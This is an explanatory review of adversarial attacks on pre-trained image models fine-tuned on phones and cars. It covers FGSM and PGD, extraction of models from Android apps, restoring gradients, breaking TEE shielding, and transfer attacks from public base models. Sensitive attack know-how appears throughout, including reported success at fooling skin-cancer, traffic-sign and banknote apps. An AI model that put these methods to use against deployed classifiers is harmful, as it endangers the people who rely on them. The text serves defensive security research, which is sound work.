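# Adversarial robustness of pre-trained models personalised on phones and other edge devices

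## Background: adversarial examples, models on devices and fine-tuning for one user

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's resistance to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. It has become a practical concern with large pre-trained models, which a developer trains once on a very large body of data and others adapt to their own tasks. These models now run on phones, in cars and on other "edge" devices, outside the developer's control. Software on the device can also continue training the model on one user's data, which is called personalisation. The personalised copy may fit its user better, but it may also be easier to fool. Examining that possibility requires terms from three fields: attacks on classifiers, fine-tuning that needs little computation, and training spread over many devices.

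An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation radius, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, ε usually limits the change to each colour value, so ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move each value in an eight-bit image by at most one step on its scale of 0 to 255. Benign accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the percentage of attacked test inputs that it still gets right.

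### How an attacker computes the change

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way, holding the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in a single step:

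x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each of these numbers, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A linear classifier with four inputs shows how the attack works. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 1, −2), and it answers "cat" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. For a cat with x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3, so the classifier is correct. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the score by subtracting ε from the inputs with positive weights and adding ε to the others. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 6ε. With ε = 0.06, the input becomes (0.54, 0.46,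 0.44, 0.56) and the score falls to −0.06, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

With only four inputs, an attack still requires a visible change. Real images have far more inputs, and the effects of small changes to them add up. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has an absolute value of only 0.01, a change of 1/255 per value can shift the score by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.015, because the noise mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, which shows that even a linear model can have them if it has enough inputs, so a model does not need to be highly nonlinear.

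They tested this on handwritten digits. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate made 99% errors under FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This perturbation is large, but the images are close to pure black and white and people can still read them. The same ε is not comparable across datasets, which matters when comparing robust accuracies from different papers.

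For a linear model FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. For a deep network it is a guess, since the gradient shifts as the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied instead on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

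The step size is α, and Π is a projection that pulls any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowed range. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The same hardened network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

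Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack which uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The evidence is decent, but the conjecture covers only gradient attacks and doesn't prove that a model is safe.

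### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples that are made afresh against the current model. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change δ, no larger than ε per value, that does the most damage. The defender then chooses weights that keep this damage small, which is the outer minimisation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights on a batch of examples, updates the weights on the altered examples, and repeats. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for common networks, which are not differentiable everywhere, but the loss still fell steadily in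 the experiments. Each update needs several extra passes through the network, which is a serious burden on a small device.

How robust a network becomes depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier partly on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large ε, their networks overfitted to the narrow family of changes FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. Their small networks, when trained with PGD, sometimes predicted one fixed class for every input, although the same networks learned the ordinary task without trouble. This suggests that it may be hard to make a hardened model compact, though these small networks were trained from scratch, not pre-trained.

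Robustness also had a price in ordinary use. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% benign accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) builds this trade-off into the loss function. It splits the robust error into two parts: inputs that the model already gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a small perturbation can change the answer. A toy example shows how far accuracy and robustness can conflict. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the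 inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

Their method, TRADES, minimises a sum of two terms. For two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign is the answer and a label y of +1 or −1, it is

φ( f(x) · y ) + max over allowed x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ )

where φ is a function that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term is the benign loss and rewards the correct answer on the unaltered input. The second is a penalty for differing outputs on the benign and the attacked input; the true label does not appear in it. A small λ makes the penalty heavy and favours robustness, while a large one favours benign accuracy. With more than two classes, the penalty can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities lie. In the strip example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows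 the strips and a very small one to the classifier that always answers "positive". TRADES leaves the choice between them to whoever sets λ.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient, which is computed from the model's weights. An attacker who has all the weights can mount a white-box attack. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only the weights of a related model, such as the public base from which the target was fine-tuned. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs. An attacker without the target's weights can still mount a transfer attack, by computing an adversarial example on another model and using it against the target.

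Mądry and colleagues measured how much the weights are worth to the attacker. Seven-step PGD computed on the hardened CIFAR-10 network itself left it at 50.0% accuracy. When they computed the attack on an independently trained copy, hardened in the same way, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy that had seen only ordinary training it was 86.0%, barely below the benign figure. (They file these under black-box attacks, since the attacker never touches the target's weights.)

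The copies behind the last number each started from their own random weights. A model fine-tuned for one user starts from weights that the attacker can download, so the last number is not reassuring for personalised models, which have much more in common with the attacker's model.

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for hardening personalised models on edge devices, has a threat model that includes a white-box and a grey-box attacker. The white-box attacker has full access to the model on the device, for instance by extracting it from an app. The grey-box attacker has the pre-trained model from a public platform such as Hugging Face, but not the weights produced by fine-tuning on the device. How much this protects the personalised model depends on how many weights the attacker lacks and what they do.

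### Backbone, classifier and low-rank adapters

An image-classification model has two parts. The backbone extracts features, a list of numbers that describes the image. The classifier is the last layer, which turns the features into labels. In ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer that Qi and colleagues use throughout, the backbone has twelve layers and represents each patch of the image by 768 numbers. The backbone's large weight matrices hold about 85 million weights. A classifier for ten classes has only 768 × 10 = 7,680 weights, plus ten offsets.

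Full fine-tuning changes all of these weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set and leaves the rest fixed, and the most widely known version comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. For a fixed weight matrix W₀, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Each square matrix in ViT-B's attention layers has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, A is 4 × 768 and B is 768 × 4, so they have 3,072 weights each and 6,144 together, about 1% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the input and output widths.

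A reduces the 768 incoming numbers to 4, and B maps those 4 to 768 outputs, which the layer adds to the output of W₀. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves like its base. LoRA-FA, a memory-saving variant, freezes A at its starting values and trains only B, which leaves 3,072 trained weights in the example. This makes the correction less flexible, because the four combinations of inputs it can respond to stay fixed and training changes only how it responds to them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that freezing A may limit adaptation when a client's data differ strongly from the rest.

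The memory saving comes mostly from storing less data about frozen weights during training. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, but only for the weights being trained. Adapted versions also take less storage. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions therefore take about 354 GB, including the shared original, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. The software switches between versions by subtracting one product BA and adding another. This makes it practical to keep a separate model for each task, or in principle for each person.

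Every device must still load the complete pre-trained model to compute anything with the adapter, as Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients*. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, that means loading more than 13 GB before any training begins.

### Training across many devices

One user often has too little data for adversarial training, and users may not want to share their data. In federated learning, devices keep their data and send only weight updates to a server, which combines them. Each participating device or user is called a client. The basic method is federated averaging (FedAvg). In each round, the server sends out the current weights, and each client trains them for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the results in proportion to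 each client's number of examples.

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 photographs, and after local training one weight is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 on the respective clients. The new shared value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.20. All three clients download it and the next round begins. If the smallest client reports 10 instead of 0.2, the average rises to 1.18. A client that sends false or harmful updates is called a Byzantine client, and plain averaging does not protect against such clients.

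With adapters, clients can upload just the small matrices. In LoRA-FA, if all clients share the same frozen A, averaging their B matrices gives exactly the average of their corrections, whereas averaging A and B separately in ordinary LoRA generally does not.

Averaging works best when clients have similar data, but they seldom do. For example, one driver's car may film snow for half the year while another never films any. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID, meaning that the mix of classes or contents differs from client to client. Local training then moves each client's copy of the model in a different direction, and the averaged model may not work well for any of them. FedProx, a modification of FedAvg, adds a penalty to each client's loss that grows as its weights move away from the shared model. The penalty keeps the copies closer together, but it also limits personalisation.

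Few experiments use data from real users. Most divide a public dataset among simulated clients using a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. In a common version, the experimenter draws one share per client for each class and divides that class's images in those proportions. A single parameter controls how uneven the shares are, with lower values making them more uneven.

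Qi and colleagues use 15 clients and a default parameter of 10, with further tests at 6 and 3 and with an even split. If they divide each CIFAR-10 class among the clients separately, each client receives on average 333 of the class's 5,000 training images, with a typical deviation of only about 100 at a parameter of 10. At 0.1 the deviation would be nearly 800, and many clients would have almost no images of a given class. The default setting is therefore only fairly mild heterogeneity. They also give each client's test images the same class mix as its training images, so the experiments don't test how well a client's model performs when its owner's surroundings change.

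### What devices can hold, and how they adapt it

Edge devices have very different limits. The Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles on which Qi and colleagues timed their method, has 32 GB of memory, and they report that real vehicles usually carry two to four of them. A phone has 8 or 12 GB, some of it used by the operating system and other apps, so it could not load Llama-2-7B at 16 bits per weight, let alone train it. Compressing the model to 4 bits per weight cuts its size to roughly a quarter. ViT-B is much smaller, and its 85 million weights fit into about 340 MB even at 32 bits each. The other machines in the timing tests were desktop graphics cards and a development kit for autonomous driving, so the timings are evidence about cars and workstations, not phones.

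The way a device adapts a model to its user affects what an attacker knows about that model. A manufacturer or app developer may ship one adapter per task, identical for every customer. Anyone who extracts the files from their own copy of the product then has the weights that run on every other customer's device, and can use them to prepare a white-box attack. The software may instead add personal context, such as recent messages or calendar entries, to the model's input and leave the weights unchanged. The weights are again the same for everyone, but the attacker does not know the whole input. An attacker who has the public base model faces a model they have not seen only when the device trains weights on its owner's data.

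Research on robust personalisation assumes this last arrangement, but it is much less clear that ordinary products use it. In *Foundational Models and Federated Learning*, Hatfaludi and Serban (2025) reviewed more than 250 articles and saw a slight shift from federated pre-training towards customising existing models, which they attributed to the cost of pre-training and to efficient methods such as LoRA. This shows research interest, but it does not measure what phones do. Qi and colleagues name no product on sale that trains separate weights for each user, and they simulated the clients in their main experiments on four data-centre GPUs. Their timing tests make it plausible that a car computer could train a personal adapter for an image model, but they do not show that manufacturers do this. For phones, even the claim that it is plausible depends on extrapolation.

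## How attackers obtain and attack a model stored on a device

A company that runs its model on a server keeps the weights on its own machines. It can limit and log each account's requests, and block accounts that behave oddly. An app that runs its model on the phone has to include the weights, so anyone who installs the app has a file containing the model's structure and weights, often stored with the list of labels. They can also run the model on as many inputs as they like without the developer seeing.

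Many developers do little to prevent copying. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, cite an earlier count in which only 47 of 120 popular apps that used deep learning protected their models in any way.

### The owner and the outsider

Papers on this subject often treat two different situations as one. In the first, the attacker is the person holding the phone, who may want to copy a model that the developer paid for or get past a check in the app, such as a face match. This attacker can give the model exact input values, read its output and try again. In the second, the phone's owner is the victim, and the attacker is an outsider who can only put something in front of the model, such as a photo in a chat, a sticker on a road sign or a message. The outsider usually can't see the model's output, and an altered image still has to work after passing through a camera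 or a chat app.

When every customer has the same weights, an outside attacker can prepare the adversarial example on their own copy of the app and show the victim only the finished image. But if the device has trained weights on the victim's data, the attacker can get those weights only through the device itself or privileged software running on it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that either kind of access is enough to copy the complete model from storage.

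### Three studies of Android apps

Three studies tested how easily such attacks work on real apps. All three examined apps from 2022 or earlier, and each had authors at Monash University, so they are not fully independent.

Huang and colleagues downloaded 62,822 apps from Google Play and extracted 267 models in TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's format for running models on phones. Of these, 182 were identical copies from a Google toolkit. The researchers compared the other 85 with TensorFlow Hub, Google's public library of pre-trained models. They treated 43 of them as fine-tuned versions of public models because each had more than 80% structural similarity to a model in the library.

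Researchers attacked ten models from apps, all fine-tuned from MobileNet, a small image network for phones, using ten images from the internet for each. They computed adversarial examples on the closest public model with eleven attack methods, then tested them on the app's model. An attack counted as successful only if people could not see the alteration. The average success rate was 23%, compared with 7% for examples computed on a randomly chosen public model.

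The attack's success rate rose with the similarity between the app's model and its public base, from 4% on a model for spotting spoiled fruit to 57% on one for skin cancer. The correlation across the ten models was 0.93. But the two models closest to their bases were also the easiest to fool with attacks built on a random public model, which succeeded 20% and 31% of the time, so part of the pattern may come from those models being fragile. Subtracting the random-model rate from each result lowers the correlation to about 0.76. Both correlations are rough estimates because they rely on only ten images per model.

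The researchers used public models as stand-ins because the TFLite software on a phone does not compute gradients. Huang and Chen (2022) also used stand-ins in *Smart App Attack*, but made them resemble the target more closely. They identified which public model a developer had started from and how much of it the developer had retrained. They then fine-tuned the same public model in the same way on the simpler task of distinguishing the class under attack from one other class.

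In a trial on a flower classifier, adversarial examples made from the public base model alone fooled the classifier on 14% of 50 images. Examples made from the two-class stand-in fooled it on 36%, or 44% when the second class was the one the classifier most often confused with the first.

Huang and Chen then searched 63,112 apps, found 53 with fine-tuned models and successfully attacked 38 (71.7%) of them. This is a percentage of apps, so it is not comparable with the 23% of images in the 2021 study. Some attacks failed because the label list was missing or there were too few images to train the stand-in, and neither problem makes a model robust.

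For three apps they also reported the success rate on 50 images each:

- A skin-cancer app misclassified 94%, and in one example it described a melanoma as healthy skin.
- A traffic-sign app misclassified 76%, and in one example it read a stop sign as a speed limit.
- An app that reads banknotes aloud to people with impaired vision misclassified 56%, and in one example it announced a 500-rupee note as 2,000 rupees.

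An outsider could plausibly attack road-sign or banknote recognition by altering a sign or handing over a doctored note. A real attack on the skin-cancer app is less plausible, because people who photograph their own skin have little reason to fool it and a stranger has no easy way to change the photo. The success rates are also for altered image files, whereas a printed sign would have to keep its effect at different distances and in different light.

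### Restoring the gradients

An attack developed on a stand-in model can fail because the stand-in is a poor match for the target, even if the target is easy to fool. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* by restoring access to the target's gradients.

A TFLite file already contains everything that determines the model's gradients, but the phone software only runs the model forwards, and many files use eight-bit whole numbers or special operations that ordinary training software cannot differentiate. REOM, a research tool, converts the file into a format for PyTorch, a common training framework, and replaces the unsupported operations with equivalents. It converted 226 of 244 models from Google Play apps (92.6%), while existing tools converted 16 (6.6%). All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations for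 which REOM found no equivalent.

The conversion changed the accuracy of nine image classifiers by at most 1.4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues then computed PGD attacks on the converted copies and tried them on the original TFLite models. For comparison, they computed the same attacks on stand-ins, similar public models that they had fine-tuned on their own images.

The table gives the average percentage of correctly classified images that each attack caused to be misclassified, with the lowest and highest percentages among the nine models in brackets. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values, unlike ε, which limits the change to each value.

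| Size of change | Attack through a stand-in | Attack with restored gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2% (0–4.6%) | 35.9% (0.6–89.0%) |
| 0.1 | 4.8% (0.2–19.6%) | 51.1% (14.8–96.1%) |
| 1.0 | 17.3% (2.0–41.4%) | 99.4% (96.3–100%) |

Attacks developed on a stand-in model fooled the skin-cancer model on 3% of images with changes of size 1.0, so a developer who tested it this way might have called it robust. With restored gradients, changes of the same size fooled it on every image. Networks without adversarial training normally fail almost completely under white-box attacks. The study added evidence that earlier tests of apps understated the danger because they lacked gradients.

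The paper's headline result compares a stand-in attack using changes of size 1.0, which succeeded 10.23% of the time, with a restored-gradient attack using changes of size 0.01, which succeeded 89.03% of the time. Both figures come from the model that small changes fooled most often. At size 0.01, restored gradients fooled four of the nine models on fewer than 3% of images. The headline result therefore exaggerates the typical gain from tiny changes, although restored gradients beat the stand-in on all nine models at every size.

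The smallest changes to an input probably matter only when the attacker owns the device, because an owner can pass exact values straight to the model and an outsider supplying a photo or a sign can't. If input values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.0 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by about two-thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. A change of size 0.01 alters each value by about 1/150 of a step, and saving the picture as an ordinary eight-bit image would erase it.

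### Newer measurements and larger models

The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues covers work published up to December 2025. The largest app survey it describes, from 2024, examined more than 200,000 Android apps and yielded 16,500 models. Extraction from the app package succeeded for 48.8% of models. Reading a model from memory or through side channels (physical traces such as timing) worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

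DeMistify, another tool from 2024, reuses an app's own code to run the model, so it does not need to read the protected file. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that encryption and code obfuscation are not sufficient protection. Even if the weights remain unreadable, the device's owner can use this method to query the model without limit.

These surveys do not cover large models separately, so we can't use them to estimate how often someone could copy a language model from a phone. If the base weights are public, an attacker can download them and has less need to copy the model from the phone. The developer can then hide only the weights from fine-tuning, which may be just a small adapter.

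Research on defences has concentrated on theft. Most of the protections that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review are intended to keep weights secret. They assigned about a third of their attack papers to adversarial attacks but found no defence papers for that category. This gap partly reflects their selection, which excluded federated training and required papers to use terms such as "on-device inference", so their review may have missed work on robust models for devices.

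### Encrypting and shielding the weights

Encryption protects a model file in storage, but the device must decrypt the weights to run the model, and the phone's owner may be able to inspect the memory that holds them. *LoREnc* (2026), a scheme for encrypting base models and LoRA adapters, therefore relies on protected hardware to hold the keys. It aims to resist known methods of reconstructing the weights but offers no formal cryptographic guarantee.

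The protected hardware is typically a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor and memory that the ordinary operating system and its apps cannot read. Arm's version for mobile devices is TrustZone. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts its secure memory at 10 to 32 MB, which is too little even for ViT-B. Running a complete network inside a TEE can also make it 50 times slower, according to *TEESlice* (2024).

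In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) still try to protect whole language models with TrustZone. They have to balance memory against speed, because weights that stay in secure memory take up space permanently, while loading them for each request delays the answer.

Other designs split the model and shield only a small part. LoRA adapters are an obvious choice, because they are small and the developer trained them on private data. With rank 4 and adapters on two matrices in each of its twelve layers, ViT-B has 147,456 adapter weights, or about 0.6 MB. The graphics processor can multiply the input by the public matrix W₀ while the TEE computes the correction BA. *CoreGuard* (2024) argues that this approach mainly suits traditional models built for one task. The approach is also slow, because data must pass between the graphics processor and the TEE at each adapted layer.

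*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic by shielding only the adapters that would help a thief most. It injects random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning (optimisation by trial and error) to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing. The most sensitive adapters go into the TEE and the rest run on the graphics processor. It also prunes the shielded adapters, which reduces both their weights and the intermediate results that cross between the two processors.

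AegisGuard took one-third to one-half as long per answer as earlier split designs and used a quarter of the TEE memory. In the security test, the surrogate, which is the thief's imitation of the model, reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when every adapter was shielded. The researchers treat shielding every adapter as equivalent to limiting the attacker to the model's outputs. If that result holds up, preventing this kind of theft does not require shielding every adapter.

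But a surrogate's accuracy is a poor predictor of the target's adversarial robustness. To compute an adversarial example, an attacker needs a model whose gradients resemble the target's, and such a model may be bad at the target's task. Most of the public models in the 2021 Android study did not have the apps' labels, yet some attacks computed on them worked. AegisGuard's 39% therefore does not measure how many adversarial examples would fool the shielded model.

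Some designs instead keep scrambled weights outside the TEE and correct the results inside it. A public base model can help an attacker undo the scrambling, because fine-tuned weights often remain close enough to the original weights to be matched with them. ArrowCloak was proposed to fix this weakness, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a way to break it. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found a separate weakness in systems that save time by reusing secret values computed in advance.

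### What a hidden adapter leaves exposed

Even perfect shielding of the adapter would still allow two attacks. The owner can run the model on unlimited inputs and use its answers for a black-box attack. The threat model in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which describes a cloud design with a private adapter and a public base, explicitly excludes extraction through legitimate outputs. An attacker can also compute adversarial examples on the public base and try them on the personalised model.

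Shielding can still make an attack considerably harder. Zhou and colleagues found that attackers did far better with the target model's gradients than with a substitute model's, and attackers cannot compute the exact gradients when the adapter is hidden. But shielding does not change the model's outputs, so an adversarial example found by another method works just as well.

TZ-LLM and AegisGuard are designed to protect a developer's model from the phone's owner. When the adapter is trained on the owner's own data, the owner needs protection instead. A TEE could then stop malicious software from copying the personal weights, which an outsider would need for a white-box attack on the personalised model. It would not stop the outsider from using the public base model to design an altered road sign, because that requires no access to the victim's device.

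## Attacks that carry over between copies of a model

An attacker who can't read a personalised model's weights can often mount a transfer attack using a closely related model: the public base model, a compressed version of a model that runs on a server, or the copy on another user's phone. The attack's success rate depends on how similarly the two models respond to small changes in the input.

### From the public base to a fine-tuned model

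An attacker who has only the base model may not know what the victim uses it for. The base model may have no classifier for the victim's labels, so the attacker has no usual classification loss to increase. Huang and Chen describe earlier attacks that fooled models whose developers froze the backbone and trained only a new classifier. A model whose backbone has also changed should be harder to fool this way.

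Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, targeted the early layers of the backbone because fine-tuning changes them less than the late ones. They found this by comparing three networks, layer by layer, before and after fine-tuning. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which all kinds of photographs share, so training on a new task changes them little.

Their attack produces a single pattern δ, called a pre-trained adversarial perturbation (PAP), which the attacker can add to any image. In its basic form, it solves

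max over allowed δ of the average, over pre-training images x, of ‖ f₁(x + δ) ‖²

where f₁ is the output of the network's first layer and ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared values. The attacker takes gradient steps on δ over images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and keeps each value of δ within ε. This requires no labels and no images from the victim's task. The pattern floods the first layer with strong activations, which later layers cannot easily separate from the real features. In a model fine-tuned on cars, for instance, the features normally picked out tyres and lamps, but the pattern raised activations across the whole image and hid them.

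A refined version also raises the response to random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, which keeps the pattern from fitting ImageNet too closely. Ban and Dong tested it on ten classification tasks with ε = 0.05, or almost 13 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The table gives the fine-tuned models' error rates with the pattern added.

| Base model | Best earlier attack, average | PAP, average | PAP, range over ten tasks |
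|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 77.8% | 45.1–96.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 59.3% | 72.2% | 11.4–95.0% |
| ViT-B | 77.7% | 95.3% | 84.0–99.5% |

The vision transformer (ViT) did worst, which matters because Qi and colleagues build Lorica on the same type of network. The ViT was also pre-trained differently from the two ResNets, so the comparison doesn't show that transformers are weaker in general.

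These rates somewhat overstate how well the attack works. They include images the model would have got wrong anyway, and Ban and Dong saved the pattern at four points during its computation and reported the best result. An attacker who can't see the victim's mistakes couldn't tell which of the four patterns worked best. But neither problem could explain an average error of 95%.

PAP is a poor attack on the base model. The basic version made ResNet-101 misclassify 37% of ImageNet images, while an older universal attack, which pushes images across the classifier's decision boundary, reached 88%. On the fine-tuned models, PAP was the stronger attack, causing an average error rate of 67%, compared with 44% for the older one. A developer who checks only how well the public model resists attack could therefore miss the patterns that are most dangerous to models fine-tuned from it.

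Ban and Dong attribute the reversal to gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients that successive images produce. When alignment is high, different images push the pattern in the same direction, so a direction found on ImageNet should also work on the victim's photographs. Alignment was 0.61 for PAP and 0.002 for the older attack. The explanation is plausible but only weakly supported by the data, because among the seven other attacks in the comparison, the one with the lowest alignment transferred best.

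On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, longer fine-tuning made the model more vulnerable to PAP. Between five and nineteen passes over the data, benign accuracy rose from 95.4% to 97.0%, while accuracy under PAP fell from 55.0% to 29.0%.

Adapters probably don't help either, because LoRA's small correction should leave the early layers responding much as they do in the base model. This is an inference, since Ban and Dong measured networks in which every layer had changed. Later, *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) applied the same approach to vision transformers, and Qi and colleagues tested Lorica against PAP.

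### From the copy on the device to the model on the server

Some companies run a large model on a server, where they can limit requests, and ship a smaller version of it to phones. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) measures how much the phone version helps an attacker target the server model.

The study produced the smaller versions in several ways. Quantisation stores weights and intermediate results as eight-bit numbers, which cuts the model to a quarter of its size. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, in this case about half. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. The study also included compact networks trained from scratch on the same data.

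Hong and colleagues then attacked the server model with ε = 8/255 on 1,000 test images. In the transfer attacks, they computed the adversarial examples entirely on the device version. In the query attack, they estimated the server model's gradient from its outputs, using the device version's gradient as a guide, and gave up on an image after 4,000 queries.

They scored transfer by the relative fooling rate. This is the server model's loss of accuracy under the transferred examples, divided by its loss under examples computed on the server model itself. If a white-box attack cuts accuracy from 91% to 1% and a transfer attack cuts it to 28%, the rate is 63/90 = 0.70. The results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were:

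| What the attacker has | FGSM transfer | PGD transfer | Average queries | Query attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No related model | – | – | 3,047 | 28% |
| A new ResNet-50, same training data | 0.17 | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
| A distilled ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| MobileNetV2, trained from scratch | 0.21 | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
| The pruned copy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| The eight-bit copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |

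The eight-bit copy was as useful to the attacker as the server model's own weights. It cut the number of queries by a factor of about 220 compared with having no related model, and by about 60 compared with training a new ResNet-50. Few attackers have the company's training data, so the real advantage probably lies between these two figures. On ImageNet, the eight-bit copy reduced the average number of queries from 2,559 to 12.

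The best predictor of transfer was the cosine similarity between the two models' input gradients. FGSM and PGD use these gradients, and eight-bit rounding and pruning hardly change them. Networks trained from scratch have less similar gradients, even when they reach the same accuracy.

Training a model further on the same data did little to stop attacks from carrying over between copies. Hong and colleagues trained a finished ResNet-50 for another 200 passes over CIFAR-10 and used it to attack the original. FGSM transfer fell from 0.82 to 0.54, but PGD transfer stayed near 1.0. The query attack needed about 70 queries instead of 20 and succeeded as often as before. The experiment shows that long fine-tuning does not in itself protect a model, but it doesn't test personalisation, because one user's data would change the weights in a different direction.

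Tests on commercial services gave mixed results. On Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the device and server models were functionally identical, and attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. On Google's AutoML, the downloaded model barely helped the attacker. PGD transfer was 0.10, and the query attack succeeded on 20% of images, compared with 23% without the model. Google's server accepted only whole-number pixel values, which can erase small changes, and Hong and colleagues had to approximate the downloaded model's gradients. The REOM converter has since made gradients available for most of the app models Zhou and colleagues tested, so the difficulty of obtaining them may no longer protect the server.

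### Making the two copies less alike

Since similar gradients make the device copy useful to the attacker, Hong and colleagues tried to pull them apart. Their defence, similarity unpairing, fine-tunes the device model f′ against the original f by minimising

L(f′, x, y) + λ · cos( ∇ₓ L(f, x, y), ∇ₓ L(f′, x, y) )

The first term keeps the device model accurate. The second term penalises the device model when its input gradient points the same way as the original model's, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The server model doesn't change.

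On a full-size CIFAR-10 network with a penalty weight of λ = 1, PGD transfer fell from 1.00 to 0.09 and the query attack's success rate fell from 100% to 15%, while benign accuracy stayed at about 91%. At λ = 10, benign accuracy dropped to 72% and PGD transfer rose to 0.86, so a heavier penalty doesn't always give better protection.

Compression weakened the result. Hong and colleagues quantised a CIFAR-10 model to eight bits and then fine-tuned it. The model kept 91% accuracy, but PGD transfer was 0.31 and the query attack still succeeded on 74% of images. When they fine-tuned before quantising, accuracy fell to 68%.

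The defence was much less effective on ImageNet. For an uncompressed ResNet-50, the average number of queries rose from 14 to about 170 and FGSM transfer fell from 1.0 to 0.48, but PGD transfer fell only from 1.0 to 0.9. With the best eight-bit version, PGD transfer was still 0.91 and the query attack succeeded on 97% of images. A newly trained ResNet-50 had PGD transfer of only 0.74, so the defended copy was still more useful to an attacker than a model they could have trained from the same data. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer or faster fine-tuning would close the gap, and they leave open whether a stronger query attack could defeat the defence.

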